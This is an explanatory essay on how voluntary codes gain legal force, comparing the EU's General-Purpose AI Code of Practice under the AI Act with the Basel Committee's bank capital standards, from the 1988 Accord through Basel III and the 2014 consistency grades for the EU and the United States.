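# Voluntary codes as a route to legal compliance: the EU's AI Code of Practice and the Basel bank standards

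## The AI code and the Basel standards: what each is and whom it addresses

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the code) is a voluntary code that the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), published on 10 July 2025. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, may sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The Basel standards are minimum rules for keeping banks safe, set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (the Basel Committee), a group of central banks and bank supervisors with its secretariat in Basel, Switzerland. They gain legal force only when a country, or the EU on behalf of its members, writes them into law.

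The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 in broad terms, and the code followed to supply detail. In banking, the detailed standards come first and are then written into law, sometimes with changes.

### Soft law

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law. According to Láncos (2019), the most cited definition is probably that of the legal scholar Snyder, who describes soft law as rules of conduct in instruments that lack binding force as such, but that may have indirect legal effects and aim at practical ones. Andone and Coman-Kund, in *Drafting EU Soft Law Instruments as Persuasive Governance Tools*, use a shorter definition, "legally non-binding norms which may entail effects in practice". They say the EU has more than 25 labels for such instruments, including recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct. The EU's courts do not use the term "soft law" and consider only whether an act is binding.

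Officials can write and revise soft law faster than a statute, and parties with different interests find it easier to agree on a text that creates no legal obligation. Critics reply that such a text can still have binding legal effects, which leaves firms unsure of their position and upsets the division of powers between institutions. Andone and Coman-Kund share some of that worry. They propose treating soft law strictly as non-binding and judging it by its power to persuade.

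International finance depends on soft law to an unusual degree. *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance* (Brummer, 2010) contrasts trade, where states coordinate through formal international organisations, with finance, where rules come from meetings of national agencies whose officials make only non-binding commitments to one another. According to the book chapter *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), one reason is that central banks and supervisors need consistent rules across borders but have no authority to impose international law. Another is that large countries, their banks and their regulators gain both from common standards and from being free to adjust them at home.

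The code and the Basel standards influence firms partly by persuasion and partly through their links to binding law. The code has legal weight because a law lets firms use it as proof of compliance. It remains voluntary, and its weight depends on how far the law accepts it as proof. The Basel standards gained legal weight when legislators copied them into binding rules. Firms must comply with those national or EU rules, and the original standards are used to judge how faithfully legislators copied them.

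### The duties in the AI Act and the three chapters of the code

The AI Act imposes its duties on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The duties apply whether or not the company is based in the EU.

Article 53, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires every provider to keep technical documentation of its model ready for the authorities and to give companies that build the model into their own systems the information they need. Each provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is one with systemic risk.

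Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

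The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives rough thresholds for which articles apply to a provider, based on the number of floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) used to train its model. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, or images or video from text, will normally count as a general-purpose AI model. Above 10^25, a hundred times as many, the AI Act presumes that the model belongs in the systemic-risk group. The provider can contest that classification, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the group if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

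The law defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broad, and so are the duties. Article 55, for example, requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity but does not define "adequate" or specify which measures providers must take.

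In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission calls the code a "voluntary tool" and says independent experts drafted it. The code has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two offer every provider a way to show compliance with Article 53. The third concerns only the small number of companies that fall under Article 55.

### Demonstrating compliance and a presumption of conformity

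Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests and a European standards body writes. Under the same paragraph, a provider that complies with such a standard receives a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers, which is stronger than what it gets by signing the code. Article 55 repeats the arrangement for models with systemic risk.

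A presumption of conformity requires authorities to treat anyone who follows a recognised technical standard as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. EU machinery law has long used this rule. For example, the law might require in general terms that a bench saw be safe, while a harmonised standard fixes how much of the blade the guard must cover. If a manufacturer builds the guard to that standard, an inspector who thinks the guard unlawful has to show why. If no such standard exists and the manufacturer follows a respected guide to good practice, a reasonable inspector will give the guide weight as evidence but does not have to assume that the saw is lawful. The manufacturer still has to show that it is.

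The code is closer to the guide, although it has more official backing than most guides. The AI Act expressly provides for codes of practice, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that this one is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, describes the legal effect of codes as limited and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not itself create duties or rights, but this one is consistent with the operative wording of Article 53(4) of the Act, which attaches the presumption only to harmonised standards.

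### Bank capital and the Basel Committee

The best-known Basel standards concern bank capital. A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with debt, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which comes from selling shares and keeping profits. Capital is funding that can absorb losses, but many people mistake it for money held in reserve. The Bank of England's *What is capital?*, an explainer for the general public, describes banks as setting a percentage aside, whereas the Bank's longer primer, *Bank capital and liquidity*, warns against that picture.

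Suppose a bank has loans worth €100 million, funded with €92 million of deposits and other debt and €8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the remaining €95 million still covers everything the bank owes, and the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank has €90 million of assets against €92 million of debt. It is insolvent, and depositors, other creditors or the taxpayer must cover the missing €2 million. With more capital, the bank could have absorbed a larger loss before becoming insolvent, and a bank with riskier loans needs more capital.

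Banks left to themselves would probably hold too little capital. Capital can cost a bank more than debt, as Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy explain in *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union*, a paper the European Central Bank (ECB) issued in April 2026. Tax rules treat the two differently, and lenders who expect a government rescue in effect subsidise the bank's borrowing. The bank also does not bear the full cost of its failure. One failure makes others more likely, as the Bank of England's *Why do we regulate banks?* points out. In the 2008 crisis, the British government had to bail out several banks, and the country went through its deepest recession for 80 years, with a million more people out of work.

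All this would justify national rules, but the case for international ones rests on competition. A country that requires more capital than its neighbours puts its own banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so each country has an incentive to keep its requirements low. Common minimum standards are supposed to remove that incentive.

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a forum of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee in 1974. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks and supervisory authorities, represented by technical officials rather than ministers or diplomats. The European Commission attends as an observer. The Committee generally meets three times a year and decides by consensus. It has no founding treaty and no legal personality.

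The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that its "decisions do not have legal force." The Committee relies instead on its members' commitments. Each member undertakes to put the standards into effect in its own jurisdiction by an agreed date and to undergo reviews of how consistently it has done so. Members may exceed the standards, which are minimums. A member that cannot avoid departing from the literal text should seek the greatest possible equivalence.

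### Who is free to refuse

Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds firms whether or not they sign the code. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A provider can also sign only part of the code. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties under the Act with fines.

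The Basel Committee writes its standards for authorities. Banks do not sign them, but must comply once their own legislator has put them into law. The EU has done this through the Capital Requirements Regulation and the Capital Requirements Directive. These acts apply to all credit institutions in the EU's internal market, around 4,654 in March 2026, even though the Committee expects its standards to be applied only to internationally active banks. Small banks get simpler rules under the acts but cannot opt out. The Committee also tracks adoption by jurisdiction rather than by bank, and its report on adoption at the end of September 2025 covered 27 jurisdictions.

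The country is therefore the one free to refuse the standards. Since they do not bind, *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* calls deviation from them "formally costless" for national jurisdictions from a strictly legal point of view. Countries do deviate, both by loosening the standards and by adding stricter requirements. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy (2026), in *Understanding the EU banking sector’s capital framework*, a newsletter article on their ECB research, estimate that the EU's more lenient departures from Basel lower capital requirements by around 10% across the system, while its stricter additions make up about 4% of the total. These figures deserve some caution because the ECB supervises the largest of these banks and has a stake in showing that its demands are not excessive, although the estimates rest on detailed supervisory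 data.

Who is free to reject the rules also affects when a firm can influence them. An AI company can argue for a softer code during the drafting and still decline to sign the result. A bank cannot decline, but it can lobby while the Committee negotiates and again in each country that turns the standard into law. The 2023 chapter argues that before the financial crisis, large banks and international finance associations had disproportionate influence on the regulators who sat on the Committee. It also argues that when countries later implemented the standards, the absence of any legal penalty made it easier for domestic interests to prevail over what the regulators had agreed in Basel.

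Whether a code or standard has legal force at the start does little to determine how far it ends up binding firms. Signing a code may commit a firm to less than it appears to, while the Basel standards, which have no legal force themselves, can become mandatory for a bank in Frankfurt. What makes voluntary rules binding in practice, and where do firms weaken them?

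## 1974 to 2008: how Basel agreements became national bank law

The Basel Committee began as a response to bank failures in 1974, not as a setter of capital standards. Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized German bank that dealt heavily in foreign currencies, collapsed that year. Lending between banks in New York came to a standstill and several other institutions nearly failed, according to *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*, a page by Citéco, the Paris museum of economics. Franklin National Bank of New York failed in the same year.

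The two failures prompted the G10 governors to create the Committee, which first met in February 1975. Its first agreement, the Concordat, divided supervision of a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between the authorities of its home and host countries. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which houses the Committee, says in its *History of the Basel Committee* that the aim was to ensure that no bank escaped supervision by operating abroad and that supervision was adequate everywhere.

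### The 1988 Accord

Capital became the Committee's main concern after 1982, when a debt crisis in Latin America threatened the large international banks that had lent there and had little capital to absorb the losses. Feldman's *The Domestic Implementation of International Regulations* (2013) cites figures from the political scientist Ethan Kapstein showing that the average ratio of capital to assets had dropped to 4.5% at the big American banks, a post-war low, and to around 2% at French ones.

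The US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they already struggled against foreign competitors, particularly Japanese ones, and that stricter rules would widen the gap. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement. A 1983 Act directed US regulators to work with their foreign counterparts on bank capital, but the talks in Basel stalled. In January 1986 the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, proposed its own new capital rules, and the American Bankers Association protested that these would put its members at a disadvantage.

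Paul Volcker, the Board's chairman, broke the impasse through a separate deal with Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England. In 1987 the two authorities proposed a common capital standard. An international bank could hardly operate without access to New York and London, so banks from Japan and the other G10 countries might have to meet an Anglo-American rule their governments had not helped write. Those countries preferred to negotiate a joint standard. The Committee published a draft in December 1987, gave national regulators six months to consult their banks, and issued the final Accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

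The BIS says the Accord was meant to make the international banking system more stable and to remove a source of unequal competition. Oatley and Nabors (1998), however, argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American politicians proposed international rules to solve a problem at home and to shift income from Japanese to American banks. They say the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to make the existing situation untenable. Feldman also reports Daniel Hemel's argument that the Board had domestic rivals in mind, because an international deal would let it limit the other US banking agencies to a choice between its preferred approach and no change.

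If the aim was to weaken Japanese banks, the Accord seems to have failed. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63% from the Accord, while its effects on the wealth of other banks' shareholders were not statistically significant. A common capital ratio leaves other advantages in place, such as a government's readiness to rescue its banks or to be patient with weak ones. Oatley and Nabors may still be right about the motive, since the finding concerns only the outcome.

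### The 8% rule

The Accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

To calculate the lower figure, a bank multiplied each asset by a percentage weight that depended on the type of borrower. The weight was 100% for an ordinary company loan, 50% for a home mortgage, and 0% for a rich country's government bonds.

A €100 loan to a company therefore counts in full, and the bank must hold 8% of it, or €8, as capital. A €100 mortgage counts as €50 and requires €4. A €100 government bond counts as zero and requires no capital. A bank that owns all three has €300 of assets but only €150 of risk-weighted assets, so it must hold €12 of capital, which is 4% of its total assets.

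The Accord also defined capital generously. Besides shareholders' funds, banks could count certain reserves and subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after paying its other creditors.

### Why states follow an agreement that does not bind them

The G10 countries wrote the Accord for their own international banks. By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had implemented it, as Quillin notes in a study of the negotiations, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for its spread. Scholars have offered several explanations for why so many countries adopted it.

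Market pressure is the simplest explanation for why countries adopted the standard. Lenders and investors may regard a bank from a country that ignores it as riskier and charge the bank more, so the bank has a reason to want its government to adopt the rules. Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, tested this and other explanations on data from 107 countries to find which economic and political characteristics went with implementing the 1988 Accord. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which Ho takes as support for the idea that countries comply to protect their reputation. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement the Accord, one of the most robust results. Some evidence linked divided government and corruption to lower compliance.

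Ho also found that countries with a past banking crisis were less likely to implement the Accord, which contradicts the idea that governments learn from their own crises. Perhaps a country whose banks are short of capital finds the rule too expensive, but a comparison across countries cannot show why officials in any one country acted as they did. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, examines in detail South Korea and Taiwan, which had no part in the negotiations, and disputes that market forces explain their compliance.

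Other scholars start from the power of the large financial centres. Beth Simmons, in a 2001 article that Feldman summarises, argues that the US market is so big that American regulators can set rules alone. Foreign regulators have a reason to copy those rules, because sound regulation is a competitive advantage. When they do not, and their lax regulation threatens American banks, the United States looks for a practical way to change their minds, such as setting conditions on access to its market. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, note that the Federal Reserve Board lets a foreign bank operate in the United States only if its home country supervises it to Basel standards.

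Reputation works differently among the supervisors. The Committee is small, and the same officials meet year after year. An agency that agrees to a standard but fails to implement it at home loses credibility with its counterparts, and Feldman expects it to find the next negotiation harder. This may explain compliance by members better than compliance by the many countries that had no seat on the Committee.

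For poorer countries, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank mattered more. Barr and Miller write that both came to treat Basel standards as a sign of sound policy, and that rich countries used the conditions on IMF and World Bank loans to push for adoption. The two bodies also review countries' banking supervision. Chile, for example, scored 76% against the Committee's general principles for supervision in an outside evaluation in 1999, and 83% in an IMF and World Bank review in 2004. But Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, a study of East Asia, doubts that the international institutions have a strong interest in exposing how far countries fall short.

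More than one of these explanations may be true, and their weight probably differs by country. The threat of losing business in New York and London fits Japan in 1987 better than it fits a country with no international banks, where an IMF loan might matter more. All of the explanations also depend on what counts as compliance. A government can enact the 8% ratio but let its banks meet it with accounts that make them look stronger than they are, or it can adopt only the parts of the standards it prefers. When the Committee replaced the Accord with the much more complicated Basel II in 2004, 88 of 107 surveyed countries outside the G10 said they intended to adopt it. Yet Jones and Zeitz found that adoption of Basel II and its successor was shallow and highly selective in most countries outside the Committee, which they attribute to the complexity of the standards and to missing infrastructure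 such as credit rating agencies. China and India kept the 1988 capital rules and adopted only the parts of Basel II on supervision and disclosure.

### Basel II and the banks' own models

The 1988 weights were crude. A loan to a secure blue-chip company and a customer's overdraft both had a weight of 100%. A bank that wanted the highest return on its capital would choose the riskier borrower, who paid more interest. *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall, 2009) describes this as one of two ways banks got around the Accord. The other was to bundle loans into securities and move them off the balance sheet, often while promising the buyers support that left much of the risk with the bank. Capital levels rose after the Accord took effect but were falling again by the late 1990s.

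Banks proposed a remedy that suited them, in which supervisors would let them measure risk themselves. The Committee had set a precedent in 1996 by allowing banks to use internal models to calculate capital for market risk, the risk of losses when the prices of traded assets move. From November 1997 the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington-based association of large banks, lobbied for similar treatment of credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. Regulators were sceptical at first. At a conference in September 1998, Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles" to setting capital requirements with banks' internal systems.

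The Committee published its first proposals in June 1999. One option was an approach based on internal ratings. The IIF set up a steering committee on the subject that month, and its working groups helped the Committee's subgroups draft parts of the new text. By the second draft, in 2001, the IIF could name seven areas where the Committee had adopted its recommendations. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee in this period, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was close to the IIF's managing director.

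Lall concludes that the large banks captured the process because they knew the agenda early and got involved first. By the time others joined, such as small banks and developing countries, the main choices had been made. Lall also notes that the 1999 proposals aimed to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the system, an objective missing from the final 2004 text.

The large banks did not get everything they wanted, and the Committee also heard from others. It issued three drafts for comment and received between 187 and 259 responses to each of the last two, mostly from banks and their associations. German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder opposed the second draft because he thought it would reduce lending to small businesses, and the Committee lowered the capital charge for such loans. Barr and Miller consider the process far more open than the closed meetings of 1988, although they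 concede that it is hard to tell whether the comments or the regulators' own discussions produced the changes. The case for models was also respectable, since the fixed weights plainly mismeasured risk. Lall's evidence of privileged access is strong, but it is weaker as proof that regulators would have chosen differently without that access.

In its final form, Basel II had three parts, which the Committee calls pillars: minimum capital, review by supervisors, and disclosure to the market. Under the first pillar, a bank could calculate its minimum capital in one of two ways. The standardised approach kept fixed risk weights, refined using outside credit ratings where a borrower had one. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year and entered it into the Committee's formula for the risk weight. The bank supplied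 only this probability in the "foundation" version, while in the "advanced" version it also estimated how much it would lose in a default, how much the borrower would owe at that point, and the maturity of the loan. Supervisors had to approve the models before a bank could use them.

A lower estimate meant less capital. In early calculations for the fourth official impact study, Lall reports, capital requirements for banks on the advanced approach fell by 15.5% on average. In those for the fifth, they fell by between 7.1% and 26.7%, while requirements for banks on the standardised approach rose by 1.7%. In *Distributional Consequences* (2014), Lall examines the negotiations as a fight within the banking sector over who would gain from the new rules.

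### How Basel II became law in the EU and the United States

The EU puts Basel standards into force by passing legislation, whereas US banking agencies issue rules under powers Congress has already given them. The table sets out the stages, including the technical standards the EU added after Basel II.

| Stage | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The Commission consults and then proposes a directive or a regulation. It can add to the Basel text, soften it or leave parts out. | The banking agencies publish a proposed rule, sometimes after an advance notice. They can depart from the Basel text or limit the banks it covers. |
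| Comment | Banks and others respond to the Commission's consultations, and the ECB gives an opinion on the proposal. | Anyone may comment in writing. The agencies must consider the comments and explain why they reject a proposed change. |
| Adoption | The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can both amend the proposal and must agree on one text. | The agencies issue a final rule, which can differ from the proposal. Congress does not vote on it but can hold hearings or change the law. |
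| Detail | Member states write a directive into national law and use any options it leaves them. The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts technical standards, which the Commission can amend before adopting them. | The agencies add guidance. A court can strike down a rule that they have not properly justified. |
| Supervision | Supervisors interpret the rules and decide whether a bank may use its own models. | Supervisors do the same. |

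The text can change at each of the first four stages. It stays the same at the last stage, but the supervisor's decisions still affect how much capital a bank must hold.

In the EU, the 1988 Accord had passed into law with little public debate, but Basel II took longer. The Commission began consulting in 2002, while the Committee was still negotiating, and named lending to small businesses and the need for rules that would suit every bank in the EU as European concerns. It proposed a directive in July 2004, a month after the Committee finished. The proposal largely followed Basel but had its own provisions on small-business loans and on banking groups that operate across borders. The Parliament complained that the Accord had come about without any democratic mandate. Its economic committee proposed 887 amendments, the Council made further changes, and the Parliament approved the directive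 in the autumn of 2005.

The 25 member states then had to write the directive into national law, and it left them considerable discretion. The ECB had asked for strict limits on the exemptions that national regulators could grant. Much of the EU's bank capital law is now in regulations, which leave member states less discretion because they apply directly, without national legislation. More of the detail has since moved to technical standards. The EU's 2024 banking package gave the EBA 139 mandates to write standards, guidelines and answers to questions, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

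Some American scholars expected the US public comment procedure to be a formality. They argued that the agencies would hear the comments and then enact what they had already agreed to in Basel. Feldman tested this on the Federal Reserve Board's rule implementing the 1988 Accord, mainly by looking at provisions on which the Board and the commenters had started from different positions. Six of these were revealing. In four, the Board kept to the Accord against the commenters' wishes. In the other two, the Board had wanted to depart from the Accord, and the commenters persuaded it to follow the Accord instead. Feldman rejects the idea that the outcome is settled in advance, but still thinks courts should examine such rules more closely, because an agency may reject a good suggestion just to keep a promise made abroad.

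Basel II met much more resistance. In 2003 the agencies asked for comments on the draft rules and on the position they should take in Basel. They received 125 comments, including more than 25 from community organisations, which had been almost absent from the Committee's own consultations. The agencies also disagreed publicly. The Federal Reserve Board broadly supported the Accord, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, attacked its complexity. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, warned that capital could fall far below what US law then allowed. When the fourth impact study pointed to large reductions in capital, the agencies postponed their proposal. Verdier (2012), in *US Implementation of Basel II*, observes that the process should have been simple because the regulators already had the necessary legal authority.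 They did not issue the final rule until 2007.

The EU applied Basel II to all its banks and let them choose between the approaches. The US agencies, by contrast, planned to require only the advanced approach, and only for about ten of the largest banking organisations, with perhaps ten more joining by choice. They dropped the foundation version because they considered it too complicated for smaller banks and too prescriptive for sophisticated ones. Thousands of other American banks stayed on a version of the 1988 rules. The United States had still not fully implemented Basel II when Lyngen (2012) wrote about it.

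Lall calls Basel II an underlying cause of the 2008 financial crisis and argues that banks had adjusted their investments to it since its publication in 2004. The Committee's chairman at the time claimed instead that the world would have been different had countries implemented it. The crisis was a poor test of either view because the rules were new in Europe and barely in use in the United States. Better evidence came from Germany, where some banks switched to their own models from 2007.

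### What German banks did with their models

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, uses the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 that applied to use internal models were the largest and accounted for about half of the loans.

These banks switched gradually because supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time. For some years, the same bank had some loans under the new approach and others still under fixed weights. It reported a default probability for both, but the figure affected its required capital only under the new approach. Many German firms also borrow from several banks, so Behn and colleagues could compare estimates for the same firm in the same year from a bank that would need less capital if it reported a low figure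 and a bank that would not. The two estimates should have been about the same, because the rules define default probability for the firm rather than for each loan.

Banks' estimates of default probability for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where those estimates determined capital. At the median probability of 0.38%, the foundation formula gives a risk weight of about 65%, so an unsecured €100 loan needs €5.19 of capital instead of the flat €8. Correcting the understatement would raise this to between €5.85 and €6.09.

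Loans under the new approach defaulted more often than loans under fixed weights in every year from 2008 to 2012, even though the banks reported a lower average default probability for them (1.8% against 2.6%). The banks also charged higher interest on them, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk they were not reporting.

The banks understated default risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where the formula is steepest and a small cut in the estimated probability therefore saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the firms defaulted. Banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities for the same firm than better-capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues estimate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have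 needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than the rules required. Most of that, €24.4 billion, was for the quarter with the lowest estimates.

The €34.7 billion is a rough calculation, and a recession at the start of the period caused more defaults than anyone had predicted. The study's comparison of two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year is stronger evidence, because bad luck cannot explain the gap between them. The comparison does not show fraud. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers once a portfolio had switched. The errors were concentrated in loans made after the reform, which fits a subtler explanation, that loan officers had less reason to enter unfavourable impressions of a borrower into the model. The gap was also wider under the advanced approach, which left more to the bank's judgement.

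The lower requirements let the 45 banks increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with fixed weights, taking business from smaller rivals. Some of that extra credit may have been useful, and Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh it against the reduced protection. They do see their results as support for later limits on banks' models, including the output floor in Basel III.

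## 2009 to 2017: Basel III and the grading of countries' rules

The 2008 crisis showed that many banks had too little capital and that some of what they counted as capital could not absorb large losses, according to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2014), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Basel Committee responded with Basel III, which it issued in 2010 and largely completed in December 2017.

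Under the earlier rules, a bank needed common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits) worth only 2% of its risk-weighted assets and could make up the rest of the 8% with weaker instruments. Basel III raised the 2% to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that uses part of the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on paying out its earnings. Basel III also introduced liquidity rules, so that a bank could survive a sudden withdrawal of funds, and a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of total exposures regardless of their risk. A bank that holds €100 of government bonds with a risk weight of zero needs no capital for them under the 8% rule but needs €3 under the leverage ratio.

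The December 2017 package revised the risk weights and introduced the output floor. Under this floor, risk-weighted assets calculated with a bank's own models may not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. If the models give €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

Like the earlier accords, Basel III did not bind a bank until its country adopted the rules. This time, the Committee set out to check what each country had done.

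### Three checks and four grades

The Basel Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012. It has three parts, which the Committee's *RCAP* page calls timeliness, consistency and outcomes. For timeliness, each member reports which standards it has adopted, and the Committee publishes the answers on a colour-coded dashboard. Consistency reviews compare a member's rules with the Basel text. Outcome reviews examine whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios the same way.

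Only the consistency reviews lead to grades, and the Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes how they work. A review takes about a year and starts with the country's self-assessment. The Committee's Secretary General chooses a team leader, usually a Committee member or an official of similar rank, and the secretariat recruits experts from other members' central banks and supervisors. The team goes through the Basel text line by line, with two assessors on each part. One flags everything that is not clearly compliant, and the other removes differences in wording that have no practical effect. A separate team of three or four people reviews the draft, and the Committee approves the report by consensus. The assessed country may comment but does not take part in the decision.

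The assessors count only rules that bind banks in law or in practice. By 2014, for example, the US agencies had put some of the Basel requirements for internal models into mostly unpublished instructions for their own examiners, and the assessors did not accept these as implementation.

The team then works out how much each remaining difference matters. Where it can, it calculates the effect on the reported capital ratios of a sample of banks. The sample should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks subject to the standard. A difference is material if it affects financial stability or gives the country's banks a competitive advantage. Where there are no usable figures, the team relies on judgement. It also asks whether a difference that is harmless now could become serious within three years. The US review found a lenient rule on insurance subsidiaries, but the ten largest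 bank groups had only small ones, with net assets below 0.3% of the parents' risk-weighted assets on average. The assessors noted that the rule could matter if a large bank bought an insurer.

The grades depend on the combined effect of the differences:

- **Compliant:** no effect on financial stability or fair competition.
- **Largely compliant:** a limited effect.
- **Partially non-compliant:** a significant effect. Until 2025 the name of this grade was "materially non-compliant".
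- **Non-compliant:** a severe effect, or no adoption at all.

Each component of a country's rules gets a grade, and so do the rules as a whole. The overall grade should normally be no more than one notch above the lowest component grade. Rules stricter than the Basel standards count as compliant, but they cannot make up for weaker rules elsewhere.

A bad grade carries no penalty. The Committee publishes the report with the country's reply and lists the serious differences for a later team to check. The country does not have to correct these differences, and it must report back only if it changes its rules.

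The Committee does mark down delay in one way, by listing a country on its website as non-compliant if it has not published all its final rules by a set date. That date is 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and 1 January 2028 for the revised risk weights. As soon as the country publishes its rules, whatever they contain, the Committee changes the grade to "to be determined" until the full review.

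### The EU and the United States in 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Committee published its reports on the EU and the United States. It graded the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant, the lowest overall grade it had given up to then, according to Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards*. It had already found Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada compliant, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014).

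Experts from rival jurisdictions helped grade each other's rules. A Canadian supervisor led the team that assessed the EU, and the team included an American expert. The head of the Swiss supervisory authority led the team that assessed the United States, and five of its seven experts came from European institutions.

The assessors graded the same six components as less than compliant in both the EU and the United States. They found all the others compliant, except one that did not apply in the United States.

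| Component | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of capital | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Credit risk, standardised approach | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Credit risk, banks' own models | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Securitisation | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| Counterparty credit risk | Non-compliant | Largely compliant |
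| Market risk, standardised approach | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| **Overall** | **Materially non-compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

The EU's worst grade concerned derivatives. If the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, the contract loses value before any default, and Basel III requires banks to hold capital against that loss. This requirement is called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge. The EU had exempted its banks' trades with pension funds, governments and almost all non-financial companies. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the EU found that the exemptions severely overstated the capital ratios of five of the 20 banks in the sample. The exemptions also gave exempt clients a reason to trade with EU banks rather than with others.

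Two departures from Basel lowered the EU's grade for its rules on banks' own models. EU law let a bank that used its own models keep many government bonds under the standardised approach permanently. Basel allows this only for minor parts of the business. The standardised approach often gave these bonds a risk weight of zero, while the models would typically have produced a small positive weight. Government exposures outside the models made up 9% of the sample banks' total exposures, and the effect on capital ratios was significant at four banks.

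The EU had also cut the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by multiplying it by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. Basel III's new buffer had in effect raised the total requirement from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets, and the discount brought it back to 8% for these loans. The EU authorities called the discount a rational response to local economic conditions. For loans whose risk banks measured with their own models, the effect was significant at three banks and close to severe at two more.

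Some of the smaller findings were debatable. Basel II gave a 35% weight to home loans when the home was worth substantially more than the loan. The EU split larger loans in two. For a €90,000 loan on a €100,000 house, the first €80,000 had a weight of 35% and the last €10,000 a weight of 100%. The assessors objected that the bank was financing part of the safety margin. The EU replied that the first €80,000 was equally well protected whoever lent the rest.

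Another dispute concerned the timing of a Basel text. The Commission had drafted its rule on banks' insurance subsidiaries in June 2011. That December, the Committee published a stricter reading of its own standard as an answer to a frequently asked question, and the assessors judged the EU's rule against that reading. Under the 2025 handbook, assessors can no longer base a finding solely on such an answer.

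The case against the United States was narrower. After the crisis, Congress had banned references to external credit ratings in banking rules. Basel's method for securitisations relied on those ratings, so the agencies used a formula instead. According to the US reply in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States, the formula required more capital on average than the Basel method. The assessors marked it down because it produced materially lower risk-weighted assets at some of the large banks. They also lowered the market-risk grade because the agencies had kept a temporary Basel rule after it expired. The agencies said they had been waiting for the Committee to finish revising the standard.

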